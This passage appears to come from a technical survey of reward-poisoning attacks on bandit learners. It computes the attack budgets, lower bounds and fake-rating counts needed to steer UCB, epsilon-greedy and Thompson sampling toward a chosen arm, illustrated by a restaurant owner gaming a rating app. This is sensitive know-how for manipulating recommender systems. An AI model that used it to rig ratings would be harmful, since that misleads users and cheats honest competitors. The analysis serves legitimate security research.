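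If C₁ and C₂ are large enough, then in the last phase of the real attack the target's average stays above μ/2, and the rival has so many zeros that its average cannot reach μ/4 until the learner has tried it many more times. By the monotonicity conditions, the learner picks the rival no more often than in the problem without an attacker. A learner that does well on both easy problems therefore picks the target most of the time in the attacked problem, even though the rival is better there. With means of 1 and 0.5, its expected regret is at least T/16.

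The theorem guarantees linear regret on at least one problem, but not that the learner picks the target T − o(T) times on every problem. Xu and colleagues prove that stronger result only for their versions of UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, provided that the target's mean is not too close to 0.

For Thompson sampling with a fixed number of arms, the number of changed rounds is again of order log T. Epsilon-greedy requires more changed rounds because it keeps choosing arms at random in the last phase, and each random choice of a non-target arm gives the learner a true reward. If the learner explores with a constant probability ε, the attacker must set enough rewards to zero to outweigh all of these, and the number of changed rounds is of order Tε/μ_target, up to logarithms. With ε = T^(−1/3), that is T^(2/3). The constants are large. At T = 50,000 and a target mean of 0.8, the formula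 in the proof requires the attacker to set the reward to zero in about 44,000 rounds, so the guarantee only becomes useful at much longer horizons. In simulation the attack succeeded with 300 changed rounds, but the number needed depends heavily on how much the learner explores.

The blind attack fails against Exp3, the randomised learner that Ma and Zhou attacked. Exp3 does not use average rewards, and its regret guarantee holds for arbitrary reward sequences. An attacker who rewrites o(T) rounds changes any arm's total reward by o(T), so Exp3's regret on the true rewards stays sublinear. Ma and Zhou's attacker had the advantage of seeing each choice.

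### The price of missing knowledge

The table gives the order of the cost, with constants dropped, for a learner with logarithmic regret.

| Attack | Needs the means | Needs the algorithm | Sees each choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, with margin ε | Yes | No | Yes | log T × Σ (L_i + ε) |
| Jun and colleagues, on epsilon-greedy | No | Yes | Yes | log T × Σ L_i + σK√(log T) |
| Jun and colleagues, on UCB with Δ₀ = σ | No | Yes | Yes | log T × (Σ L_i + σK) |
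| Liu and Shroff | No | No | Yes | log T × Σ (L_i + 4β(1)) by their theorem; probably more on UCB |
| Rangi and colleagues, reporting 0 | No | No | Yes | (K − 1) log T / μ_target² |
| Xu and colleagues, on UCB | Yes | Yes | No | K log T / μ_target², counted in rounds |

Not knowing the means adds a noise-dependent term to the attack cost, though it need not add anything when the rewards have a known lowest value. Not knowing the algorithm mainly keeps the attacker from reducing the cost, since he cannot tune Δ₀ to UCB's bonus and must keep a safety margin that some learners would not require. An attacker who sees every choice can rely on the learner's regret guarantee alone, but a blind attacker has to know that the learner is mean-based, because against Exp3 no sublinear number of changed rounds would force linear regret.

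Xu and colleagues offer a version of the blind attack for unknown means. The attacker keeps all rewards at 0 until he has a reliable lower estimate of the target's mean, then uses it to set C₁ and C₂. The attack cost against UCB stays of the same order. But he judges the estimate by how many times the learner has picked the target, so he needs some information about the learner's choices.

The blind attacker must also know the horizon T, since C₁ depends on it. Against UCB, he can overestimate T. In the example with a target mean of 0.8, planning for 50 million rounds instead of 50,000 raises C₁ only from 34 to about 55. Against epsilon-greedy, where the budget grows with T^(2/3), the same overestimate multiplies the budget by 100. Attackers who estimate the means must know σ or an upper bound on it, because an underestimate makes β(n) too small and voids the guarantee.

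Every attacker in the table can also rewrite the learner's rewards directly, and Jun and colleagues, like Liu and Shroff, let the attacker change them by any amount. Zeng and colleagues regard both assumptions as unrealistic, and neither holds for the restaurant owner with fake accounts. The blind attacker also has to be present when the learner starts. If the app already holds thousands of genuine ratings for restaurant A, a few dozen ratings of zero will barely move its average.

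## The smallest budget that works against UCB and epsilon-greedy

Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the horizon can attack UCB at a cost of order √(log T), but they left open whether the attacker needs to know the horizon and whether a lower cost is possible. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) answers both questions. The results below come from the 2024 conference version, which also covers epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. As is standard, the attacker sees each choice and may change any single reward by any amount. The UCB results depend heavily on there being no limit on the size of a change.

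### One large change is cheapest

Take two arms, with the worse one as the target, and write L for the better arm's lead over it. If the attack works, UCB picks the target in almost every round, so the target's bonus shrinks to nearly nothing and its score stays close to its mean. The better arm, after n tries, has a bonus of up to 3σ√(log T / n). For UCB to leave it alone until round T, its reported average must lie at least that far below the target's mean. Its true average is about L above the target's mean, so the attacker has to subtract

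n × (L + 3σ√(log T / n)) = nL + 3σ√(n log T)

in total. Both terms grow with n. The table gives the amounts for T = 1,000,000, σ = 1 and L = 1.

| Tries of the better arm | How far its average must lie below the target's mean | Average change per try | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 17.8 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 212 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 1.35 | 1,353 |

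UCB tries every arm once at the start, so the better arm gets at least one try. The smallest attack that works subtracts about 12 from the reward of that try and does nothing for the rest of the million rounds. An attacker who knows T but not the means must subtract a few extra σ to allow for noise. He also needs UCB to try the target first, so that he can compare the better arm's reward with the target's. Otherwise he may have to wait for the better arm's second try, which raises the total to about 18.

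In the restaurant example, with σ = 0.5, the owner of C would change the first ratings of A and B to about −5.1 each. The total change is 11.7, and the app then sends every later diner to C. But ratings run from 0 to 1, so any app that checked the range would reject these values.

The same calculation works for other learners. The cost of holding down an arm is the number of visits the learner makes to it regardless of what the attacker reports, multiplied by the average push each visit needs. UCB makes one such visit, which needs a push of L + 3σ√(log T). The lead L enters the cost only once, so its contribution doesn't grow with T.

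### An attack that does not need the horizon

If the attacker doesn't know T, he can't tell how large the single change has to be. A change just large enough to last a million rounds stops working soon afterwards, because the neglected arm's bonus keeps growing until UCB tries the arm again. The attacker then has to intervene again, and if he uses the same modest change every time, UCB returns to the arm about log T times.

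Zuo's solution is to make the push grow geometrically with the number of tries. The attack is the one by Jun and colleagues, with their fixed margin parameter Δ₀ replaced by 3σeⁿ. Whenever UCB picks a rival for the nth time, the attacker lowers the reward until the rival's reported average is at most

(target's average) − 2β(N_target) − 3σeⁿ,

where β is the confidence radius from the previous section. The last term is 8.2σ after one try, 22σ after two and 60σ after three.

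UCB tries each rival at most ½ log log t times by round t, rounded up. Suppose it has tried a rival n = ½ log log t times by some round before t. Then eⁿ equals √(log t), so the push is 3σ√(log t). No arm's bonus exceeds that by round t, even after a single try. The target's average may have fallen since the push, but by no more than the 2β that the attacker allowed for. The rival's score is still below the target's, so UCB doesn't pick it. The limit is 2 tries at both a million and a trillion rounds, and it reaches 3 only after about 5 × 10²³ rounds.

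The total change to a rival that UCB has tried N times is at most

N × (L + 4β(N) + 3eσ√(log T)).

The factor e appears because the last push may be up to e times larger than necessary. The total cost over all rivals is of order Kσ√(log T) + Σ L_i, ignoring factors of log log T. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every T at once.

Zuo simulated the attack with two arms and normally distributed rewards over a million rounds. In every run UCB picked the better arm at most twice. With σ = 1 and a lead of 1, the average cost was 15.9, against 241.7 for the attack by Jun and colleagues. With σ = 0.1, the costs were 2.4 and 129.4. The older attack's costs are within about 6% of 9 log T × (L + σ), the bound in its theorem for Δ₀ = σ, so Zuo probably used that setting. An attacker who knew T could have used a much larger margin Δ₀ and kept the cost far below 241.7. The comparison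 therefore measures the advantage over an attack with a fixed margin, and most of that advantage comes from UCB trying the better arm once or twice instead of about 124 times.

The 15.9 is easy to reproduce. With δ = 0.05 and every reward equal to its mean, the first push is L + 2β(1) + 3eσ = 1 + 6.2 + 8.2 = 15.4. The bonus doesn't offset this push until about round 10¹⁰. The theorem is much looser here, as its formula gives about 83 with N = 2.

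Around round 10¹⁰, however, UCB tries the better arm a second time, and the attacker has to lower the average of its two rewards to 22 below the target arm's. This raises the total change to the rewards from 15.4 to about 46, where it stays until about round 10⁴⁷. An attacker who assumed a horizon of 10¹⁰⁰ rounds would need about the same total, but in a single change at the start. For practical purposes, not knowing the horizon is a minor obstacle. Zuo suggests that the extra factor of log log T comes from not knowing T, but this factor is between 2 and 4 at any horizon that a real system could reach.

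The growth rate of the push matters more. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020), an early version of the same paper, used a push of 3σ × 1.1ⁿ. With that push, UCB in the example above would try the better arm six times in a million rounds, and the cost would be about 38. Both growth rates give a cost of the same order, because the bound describes only how the cost grows with T.

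### Why no attack on UCB can cost much less

For the lower bound, Zuo considers two arms with normally distributed rewards. If T is large enough and the attacker spends less than

L + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1,

then with probability at least 0.9, UCB picks the better arm more than T/26 times. An efficient attack needs that number to be o(T), so it has to cost more than this.

The proof starts from an attack that succeeds and works out what the attacker must have paid. Suppose UCB picked the better arm at most T/26 times, and look at the last round t in which it picked the target. This round must come in the last 4% of the run, and by then UCB has tried the target at least 25 times as often as the better arm. Write N₁ and N₂ for the number of tries of the better arm and the target. Since UCB picked the target in round t, the target's score was at least as high:

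(target's reported average) + 3σ√(log t / N₂) ≥ (better arm's reported average) + 3σ√(log t / N₁).

The attacker can shift an arm's reported average by at most what he has spent on that arm divided by its number of tries. Money spent on raising the target is almost wasted, because the change is spread over at least 25 times as many rewards. If C is his total cost, the two shifts together come to at most C/N₁. With probability 0.9 the true averages lie within β of the means. Putting this into the inequality gives

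C/N₁ ≥ L + 3σ√(log t / N₁) − 3σ√(log t / N₂) − β(N₁) − β(N₂).

The three terms with minus signs are limited. The target's bonus is at most a fifth of the better arm's, and its confidence radius is at most 0.29 of the better arm's. The radius β(N₁) is itself at most 2σ√(log t / N₁). Zuo subtracts all of them and puts what is left at L + 0.22σ√(log t / N₁) or more. Multiplying by N₁ gives

C ≥ N₁L + 0.22σ√(N₁ log t),

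which has the same form as the cost formula for the attacker, with 0.22 in place of 3. It is smallest at N₁ = 1, so even an attacker who keeps UCB to a single try must spend L + 0.22σ√(log t). Zuo's 0.22 is slightly too high when N₁ is very large, because the proof takes off only 0.2 for the target's bonus, where a fifth of 3 is 0.6. That doesn't upset the theorem, since N₁L alone is then far above the threshold.

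The order √(log T) is therefore right, up to the log log factor for attackers who don't know T. The constant is not. At a million rounds with σ = 1 and L = 1, the theorem's threshold is only 0.8, while the single-change attack costs 12.2. Most of the difference comes from using one noise allowance for every value of N₁. When the better arm has had one try, β(1) is about 2.9σ (at δ = 0.1) however long the run is, and so becomes small next to 3σ√(log T). If we keep the inequality as it stood before the rounding, the minimum is still at one try, and the attacker must pay at least about

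L + 3σ√(log T) − 2.9σ,

or 9.2 at a million rounds and 13.9 at a trillion. An attacker who knows the means and T pays 12.2 and 16.8 on average. The smallest budget for this version of UCB is thus known to within about a quarter.

This budget is far less than UCB's regret. Without an attack, UCB would try the worse arm in this example roughly 9 log T = 124 times in a million rounds, losing 1 each time. The general argument from regret to attack cost gives a budget of the same order as the regret, which is enough against any suitable learner. In this example, that is about ten times what the attacker needs against UCB, provided the attacker may report a reward of −11.

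### Epsilon-greedy makes visits that nobody can prevent

Epsilon-greedy has no exploration bonus, so the attacker only needs to push the better arm's reported average just below the target's, which takes a change of about L per visit. But he cannot reduce the number of visits. If the learner explores with probability cK/t in round t, each arm gets about c log T random visits regardless of its rewards. The attacker sees each visit before he acts, but he still has to lower the reward every time.

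One large change at the start doesn't help the attacker against epsilon-greedy. After n visits, the better arm's genuine rewards total about nL more than n rewards from the target arm would. To keep the better arm's reported average below the target's, the attacker must have subtracted at least nL by then, whether all at once or over the n visits. If he subtracts 12 from the first reward, the genuine rewards that follow raise the average again, and after about a dozen visits the better arm is back ahead. The same change works against UCB because it stops the visits to the better arm.

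The expected cost is therefore about cL log T for two arms. The attack by Jun and colleagues reaches this order, and its noise term grows only as √(log T). Zuo's lower bound shows that no attack can reach a lower order: for large enough T, an attacker who spends at most

cL log T / 6

fails with probability at least 0.8, in the sense that the learner picks the better arm more than T/4 times.

The proof again looks at a late round, this time the last non-random round in which the learner picked the target. Suppose the learner picked the target in at least three quarters of all rounds. With high probability, only 2c log T or fewer of these picks were random, so the last non-random one comes after round T/2. In that round the target had the higher reported average. By the same accounting as before, the attacker must have spent at least

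N₁ × (L − 2β(N₁)).

With high probability, the better arm has had at least ½c log T random visits by then. When T is large enough that β(N₁) < L/3, the bracket is at least L/3. The 1/6 in the theorem is the product of this 1/3 and the ½ in the number of visits.

The theorem requires a very large T. With c = 1, the proof's limits on the number of random visits require T to be at least about 10²⁵. With σ = 1 and L = 1, the condition on β(N₁) requires T to be around 10²⁴⁰. The theorem therefore establishes the order of growth but gives no guarantee at any horizon a real learner will reach. At those shorter horizons, cL log T is still a sensible estimate of the cost because it comes directly from the expected number of visits. The actual cost will vary a good deal from run to run, though, because it depends on only about 14 noisy rewards from the better arm.

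### UCB and epsilon-greedy at real horizons

The table compares the costs for two arms with σ = 1, L = 1 and exploration rate c = 1. The first two UCB columns are for an attacker who knows T. The column for unknown T uses Zuo's attack with δ = 0.05 and assumes every reward equals its mean.

| Horizon T | UCB: 3σ√(log T) | UCB: with the lead added | UCB: T unknown | Epsilon-greedy: L log T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
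| 10³ | 7.9 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 6.9 |
| 10⁶ | 11.2 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 13.8 |
| 10⁹ | 13.7 | 14.7 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| 10¹² | 15.8 | 16.8 | 46 | 27.6 |

An attacker who knows T needs a budget of about 11 against UCB and 14 against epsilon-greedy at a million rounds, and about 16 and 28 at a trillion. Epsilon-greedy requires the larger budget at long horizons, but the ratio of L log T to 3σ√(log T) grows very slowly, reaching 10 only at about 10³⁹¹ rounds. Below about 55,000 rounds, UCB requires the larger budget even if the attacker knows T. If the attacker doesn't know T, UCB also requires the larger budget at a trillion rounds, because the second push has already happened.

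In the early version of the paper, Zuo called UCB "perhaps the most easily exploitable algorithm" compared with randomised ones such as epsilon-greedy. That is right about how the attack budget grows with T, but it is weak advice for someone choosing a learner for a system with a million users, because at that scale the constants determine which of the two takes a smaller budget to attack.

Which learner takes a smaller budget to attack depends partly on the size of the lead L relative to the noise σ. The UCB budget depends mainly on σ and the epsilon-greedy budget on L. At a million rounds and c = 1, the two are equal when the lead is about 0.87σ. If ratings have σ = 0.5 and the better restaurant leads by 0.1, steering UCB takes a budget of about 5.7, while the forced visits of epsilon-greedy require only 1.4 plus the noise term.

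The 3 in UCB's bonus is also a choice. Jun and colleagues obtained it by setting a parameter of a more general UCB rule to 4.5. The regret guarantee holds for any value above 2, so the bonus can be as small as just over 2σ√(log t / N). With a bonus that small, the attack cost over a million rounds falls from 12.2 to about 8.4. Shrinking the bonus to make UCB learn faster therefore also reduces the budget an attacker needs to steer it.

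The exploration rate of epsilon-greedy has the largest effect on the budget, and c = 1 is well below what its regret guarantee requires. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) proves logarithmic regret for rewards between 0 and 1 when the learner picks a random arm with probability cK/(d²t), capped at 1. In that proof, d must be no larger than the smallest gap and c must be large enough, for example above 5. In the notation used here, c is then at least 5/d². With means of 0.9 and 0.5 and d = 0.4, that minimum is about 31, which gives each arm about 330 random visits in a million rounds. The attacker has to take 0.4 off the better arm's reward on each of its random visits, for a total of about 134. A single unlimited change against UCB with σ = 0.5 would need a budget of about 6.

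For a learner tuned in this way, a smaller lead means the attacker needs a larger budget. The push per visit shrinks in proportion to L, but the number of visits grows as 1/L², so the required budget is roughly 5 log T / L. The exploration that protects the learner also adds regret when there is no attack. The same random choices land on the worse arm just as often and lose L each time, so with two arms the regret from exploring equals the budget the attacker would need.

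Designers may also set the exploration rate lower than the guarantee requires. Auer and colleagues tested epsilon-greedy on seven reward distributions over 100,000 rounds. With the best rate for each distribution, it almost always had the lowest regret of the learners they compared. But no single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance fell quickly away from the best value. When the rate was too small, regret grew linearly. A learner with c = 1 may therefore fail on some problems even without an attacker, in which case the 14 in the comparison is the budget needed to steer a learner that has no regret guarantee.

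If epsilon-greedy's exploration rate falls as t^(−1/3), the number of forced visits grows as T^(2/3), and so does the cost of the attack. If the rate were constant, the cost would grow in proportion to T, and Zuo bases one of the paper's defences on this.

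## How Thompson sampling compares with UCB

The attack cost for Thompson sampling is of the same order as for UCB. Thompson sampling chooses arms at random, as epsilon-greedy does, but the attacker can shift the learner's beliefs far enough that its draws almost never favor any arm other than the target.

### How long one push lasts

Take the version with normal beliefs, in which an arm's draws scatter around its reported average with a standard deviation of 1/√n after n tries. The target has many tries, so its draws stay close to its mean. If the attacker has pushed a rival's average g below that mean, the rival wins a round only when its draw lands g√n standard deviations above its average. The probability of this is at most exp(−n g²/2). Over T rounds the expected number of wins is at most T × exp(−n g²/2), which falls to 1 when

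g = √(2 log T / n).

With a million rounds and one try, g is 5.3. The exact probability of a win is then about 7 in 100 million per round, so the learner has about a 7% chance of returning to the rival during the run.

UCB needs a push of 3σ√(log T / n), which differs from the push for Thompson sampling only in the constant. As with UCB, the total change is smallest when the attacker makes one large change on the first try. That change is L + √(2 log T), where L is the rival's lead over the target. With UCB the attacker can calculate the round in which the learner will try the rival again, but Thompson sampling may try it again in any round. If it does, the attacker has to push again, which adds about 3.2 to the total when L = 1.

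The constants are equal when σ is about 0.47. In the restaurant example, with σ = 0.5, the owner of C needs a total change of about 11.0 against Thompson sampling and 11.7 against UCB. The gap widens as σ moves away from 0.47, because UCB's bonus grows with σ while the width of this belief is always 1/√n. A designer could instead match the belief to the noise by giving it width σ/√n. The push would then be σ√(2 log T / n), which is less than half of UCB's at every noise level. It would be about 70% of UCB's if UCB used the smallest bonus its guarantee allows.

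### Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling

Zuo gives an attack on Thompson sampling that works without knowing T. The learner first tries each arm once. It uses a flat prior, which favors no values of the means, and assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The true rewards only have to be sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The attacker has the same powers as against UCB.

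Whenever the learner picks a rival for the nth time, the attacker lowers the reward until the rival's average is at most

(target's average) − 2β(N_target) − 4eⁿ − √(8 log(π²K / (3δ))).

The last two terms deal with the randomness of the draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, every draw in every round t lies within

ζ(t) = √(2 log(π²Kt² / (3δ)))

of its arm's average. To be safe, the attacker needs a gap of 2ζ(t), one ζ(t) for a lucky draw of the rival and one for an unlucky draw of the target. This is at most 4√(log t) plus the constant last term. After ½ log log t tries, 4eⁿ equals 4√(log t), so the gap is wide enough and the learner leaves the rival alone until round t. It therefore tries each rival at most ½ log log t times, rounded up, just as UCB does.

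With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this holds for every T at once, and the total cost is of order

K√(log T) + Σ L_i + K(σ + 1)√(log(π²K / (3δ))),

ignoring factors of log log T. One lemma in the proof puts the draws within ζ(t)/n of the average, which is too tight after the first try. The correct range is ζ(t)/√n, as in the 2025 work by Zeng and colleagues on fake data. Since the proof uses only the wider range ζ(t), the theorem stands.

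Zuo simulated both attacks with two arms over a million rounds. The table shows their average costs for a lead of 1, alongside the lowest cost of a single change by an attacker who knows T and the means (ignoring noise in the target's average).

| Noise σ | UCB: single change | Thompson: single change | UCB: Zuo's simulation | Thompson: Zuo's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
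| 1 | 12.2 | 6.3 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 6.3 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

In the simulations at σ = 1, the attack cost was higher against Thompson sampling than against UCB, though an attacker who knew T would have about half the attack cost against Thompson sampling. The size of the safety allowances explains this. Zuo's first push leaves a gap of more than 12 even at σ = 0.1, where 5.3 would be enough. At σ = 2, the noise matters enough that the attack cost is higher against UCB in the simulations too.

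The simulated costs are also lower than the published attack would produce. With δ = 0.05, σ = 1 and a lead of 1, the published attack's first push is 24.4. Zuo's proof of the cost bound uses 2.9eⁿ instead of 4eⁿ, and a slightly smaller constant term. Those values give a first push of 19.5 at σ = 1 and 13.9 at σ = 0.1, so the simulations probably used them.

### The lower bound

For two arms with normally distributed rewards and a large enough T, Zuo proves that an attacker who spends no more than

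L + 0.1√(log T)

fails with probability at least 0.81, in the sense that the learner picks the better arm more than T/10 times. The proof has two stages. Between rounds T/5 and T/2, so small a budget leaves the better arm a chance of at least T^(−0.1) of winning each round, which adds up to at least T^0.8 visits. By then the attacker's changes are spread over so many rewards that they barely move the average, and in the second half of the run the better arm wins more than 40% of the rounds.

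The proof replaces the averages of the true rewards with their means, and so ignores the reward noise. This gap looks fixable for large T, because the noise in the first few rewards does not grow with T.

As with UCB, the threshold has the right order, √(log T), but its constant is loose. At a million rounds and L = 1 the threshold is 1.4, while the single change has size 6.3. An example suggests that the true minimum is close to 6.3. Suppose the attacker lowers the better arm's first reward by only 3 and changes nothing else. That arm's average is then 2 below the target's, and its draw wins about one round in 44. After the second try, the reduction is averaged over two rewards and the gap shrinks to 0.5, so the arm wins about one round in four. After the third try the gap is gone. An attacker who makes too small a change at the start loses control quickly, because each try adds an unaltered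 reward that makes the next try more likely.

Epsilon-greedy's random choices ignore the estimates, so no push can reduce its forced visits to the better arm, about 14 in a million rounds at c = 1. A push of 5.3 reduces Thompson sampling's expected visits to 0.07, and a larger push reduces them further. The cost of attacking Thompson sampling therefore grows only as √(log T) rather than log T.

### Liu and Shroff's simulations

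Liu and Shroff had expected Thompson sampling to resist attack better than learners that rely on averages alone, at least when the attacker edits the log once before the learner retrains. The attacker wants the learner to pick the target arm in the next round with probability at least 1 − δ. Under Thompson sampling, that probability is an integral that is hard to work with, so Liu and Shroff replace this requirement with a stricter one: the probability that a rival arm's draw beats the target's, summed over all rivals, must be at most δ. This condition is convex, so a standard optimiser can find the smallest edit that meets it.

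Liu and Shroff tested the attack on five arms with noise of 0.1. The target arm had a mean of 0, and they drew the other means at random between 0 and 1. In each of 1,000 trials, the attacker edited a log of 1,000 rounds, with δ = 0.05. Every attack succeeded. They measured the effort as the square root of the summed squared changes to the rewards, divided by the square root of the summed squared original rewards. This ratio stayed below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

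These ratios are small because the attacker can raise the target's few rewards instead of lowering the best arm's many rewards. If the best arm has a mean of 0.8 and about 990 tries, the original rewards have a norm of about 25. Raising the average of a target with two tries by 0.8 requires a change with a norm of 1.1, or 4.5% of the original norm. Lowering the best arm's average by 0.8 would require a change of nearly 100%. UCB takes the least effort to attack because an arm it passes over has a score that is only slightly too low. A target with two tries already has a bonus of 0.56, so the attacker has to raise its average by only about 0.27, which requires a change of 1.5%.

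Liu and Shroff's formula for the Thompson sampling belief divides the average by σ², probably by mistake. At σ = 0.1, this would make every gap look a hundred times as large. They do not say whether the simulations used this formula, but using it would change the effort in the example above by less than one percentage point.

The ranking changes when the attacker has to control the learner for a whole run. In Liu and Shroff's simulations of ACE, their attack for unknown algorithms, the attack cost was lower against Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy than against UCB. They explain that the first two settle quickly on the arm that looks best, while UCB keeps exploring.

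A rough calculation supports this for Thompson sampling. After N tries, ACE leaves the rival about 4σ√(log N / N) below the target. If the learner's belief has width σ/√N, the rival's draw would have to land 4√(log N) standard deviations above its average to win, which has a probability below N^(−8). Zuo's learner, whose belief has width 1/√N, would be much harder to attack at the simulated noise level of 0.1. The gap is then only 0.4√(log N) standard deviations, so after 10,000 tries the rival would still win about a tenth of the rounds, and the number of visits would grow roughly as T^0.93, which is barely sublinear. The same attack can therefore succeed with little corruption against one version of Thompson sampling and be close to useless against another.

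### Fake ratings on a fixed scale

The attacks above rely on very large changes or on editing the log. Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead study an attacker who uses fake accounts. He waits until the learner has tried a rival log T / δ₀² times, where δ₀ is a margin he chooses, and then adds enough of the worst ratings to suppress it. For Thompson sampling, the theorem requires the target's mean to exceed the lowest possible rating by more than 2√(log T). At a million rounds that is 7.4, which is wider than a five-star scale. The requirement is this large because the theorem treats the target as if the learner had tried it only once. If the target has been tried as often as the rival when the attacker acts, the allowance for random draws shrinks to about 4δ₀, so the attack may work where the theorem gives no guarantee.

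In the 2026 work by Zeng and colleagues, the attacker plants his fake ratings before the learner starts. When his target is near the bottom of the scale, he gives it top ratings and the rivals bottom ratings. Against Thompson sampling with the same normal beliefs, the number of fake ratings he needs is, to leading order, at most

3 × ((K − 1) γ² T² / (4R²))^(1/3), with γ² = 2 log(π²KT² / (3δ)),

where R is the width of the scale. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner then picks the target in every round. The result assumes that the log holds only a few genuine ratings per arm.

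The UCB formula has 9σ² log T in place of γ². With ten arms, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05, a scale from 0 to 1 and a million rounds, the attacker needs about 161,000 fake ratings against Thompson sampling and 124,000 against UCB. Thompson sampling isn't necessarily safer, though. The factor γ² is roughly 4 log T because the proof covers every draw in every round, and using the threshold of 2 log T from the simple calculation would lower the Thompson sampling figure to about 119,000. Zeng and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for UCB but none for Thompson sampling.

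For epsilon-greedy with c = 1, their construction needs only about 31,000 fake ratings, although it assumes that the attacker wrote the entire log and lets the learner make up to 234 random visits to the rivals. Epsilon-greedy needs the fewest fake ratings of the three here because the attacker only has to outweigh the few genuine ratings that random visits will bring in, without having to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the rivals.

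The difference also affects how he divides the fake ratings. If he holds the target's average at a height ρ above the bottom of the scale, the number of fake ratings he needs for the target grows in proportion to ρ. The number he needs for the rivals falls as 1/ρ² against UCB and Thompson sampling, because their uncertainty shrinks only as 1/√n, and as 1/ρ against epsilon-greedy. The split that needs the fewest fake ratings gives the target two thirds of them against UCB and Thompson sampling, and half against epsilon-greedy.

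Zeng and colleagues tested the Thompson sampling attack on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The target was a film that only 1.6% of its raters had liked. The learner picked the target in every round after it started, in every repeat of the experiment. The comparison attack set the reward to 0 whenever the learner picked another film. Its attack cost was lower only with the smallest number of films, and the learner still picked other films in that case.

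### Linear and contextual versions

Thompson sampling also has linear and contextual forms, in which the learner draws a shared parameter or uses information about each user. Reward-poisoning attacks specifically on these forms seem to be rare, and none from 2025 or 2026 is well known. *Learning to Attack* (2026) studies an attacker who alters the user information. The linear bandit experiments in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) include LinUCB and transformer-based learners. At least one defence exists: *Corruption Robust Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits* covers both ordinary and contextual linear bandits. Results that hold for every no-regret learner also apply to linear Thompson sampling wherever it has a regret guarantee.

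### The three learners compared

In the table, the attacker sees every choice, knows σ and can change any reward by any amount. The lower bounds are for two arms with normally distributed rewards and a large T. The cost orders leave out log log factors and terms that depend only on K, σ and δ.

| Learner | What brings it back to a suppressed arm | Order of attack cost | Budget below which the attack fails | Conditions |
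|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | An exploration bonus that grows until it outweighs the push | Kσ√(log T) + Σ L_i | L + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1, with probability 0.9 | Bonus of 3σ√(log t / n) |
| Thompson sampling | A lucky draw, which becomes rarer as the push grows | K√(log T) + Σ L_i | L + 0.1√(log T), with probability 0.81 | Normal belief of width 1/√n, flat prior |
| Epsilon-greedy | Random choices that ignore the rewards | c log T × Σ L_i + σK√(log T) | cL log T / 6, with probability 0.8 | Exploration rate of cK/t |

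## Attacks limited to valid rewards

The lowest-cost attacks on UCB and Thompson sampling use rewards far below any that a real app accepts. Clicks can only be 0 or 1, for example, and star ratings can only be whole numbers from 1 to 5. An attacker limited to such values can still steer the learner at sublinear cost, but the cost is higher. The increase depends mainly on how far the target arm's mean reward lies above the bottom of the range.

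### Why one false rating no longer silences an arm

On a scale that starts at 0, no attacker can push a rival's average below 0, so the rival's UCB score is never lower than its exploration bonus. UCB goes back to the rival whenever that bonus exceeds the target's score. With the usual bonus of 3σ√(log t / N), the rival needs about

9σ² log T / μ_target²

tries before its bonus shrinks to the target's mean. The attacker cannot reduce this number, because reporting 0 every time is already the most he can do.

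In the restaurant example, with σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the owner of C reports every rating of A and B as 0. UCB still tries each of them about 122 times, and he lowers the rating by 0.8 or 0.7 each time, for a total of about 182, compared with 11.7 without the limit.

Rangi and colleagues prove that if all reported rewards lie between 0 and 1, no attack can stop UCB from trying every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, once t is large enough. The bound applies from about round 13,000 with two arms and about round 644,000 with ten. It is deterministic because it follows from UCB's selection rule alone.

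They derive a lower bound on the attack cost from it. If the attacker changes rewards by at most (log T)^(1−x) in total, for some x between 0 and 1, UCB's regret stays sublinear. With x = 1/2, the budget is √(log T). A budget of this order is enough when rewards are unbounded, but it leaves UCB with regret of order √T when they are bounded. The smallest budget that works against UCB therefore grows as log T instead of √(log T).

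Restricting the attacker to valid rewards matters less against epsilon-greedy, because the attack doesn't need large changes to the rewards. If the target arm's mean is well above the lowest valid reward, the attacker can succeed with valid rewards alone.

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the comparison to reinforcement learning, where a learner's choice also affects the situation it faces next. An attack is provably harder there too when the altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

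### Targets near the bottom of the range

The table shows the effect of dividing by μ_target² when the target is unpopular. It assumes ten arms, σ = 0.5, a million rounds, and an attacker who reports 0 for every non-target choice and leaves the target's rewards alone. It also accounts for the target's own small bonus.

| Target's mean | Tries of each rival | Rounds spent on other arms |
|---|---|---|
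| 0.5 | 122 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 2,800 | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.016 | 53,000 | 48% |
| 0 | 100,000 | 90% |

In the last row, all ten arms average 0, and UCB rotates through them. The attacker has changed every non-zero reward he could and gained nothing, so he must also raise the target's rewards.

### Raising the target's rewards by a little

Raising the target's rewards requires the attacker to change the reward in nearly every round, but the size of each raise can shrink as the horizon grows. The following calculation is direct and is not a published theorem, although Ma and Zhou have proved a result of the same form for a related setting.

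Suppose the target always gives 0. The attacker reports ρ whenever the learner picks the target, and 0 whenever it picks anything else. The learner then faces a fixed problem in which the target leads by ρ. Raising the target's rewards costs at most ρT. If the learner's regret is at most R(T), it makes at most R(T)/ρ other choices, and each of these costs the attacker at most 1. Therefore

cost ≤ ρT + R(T)/ρ.

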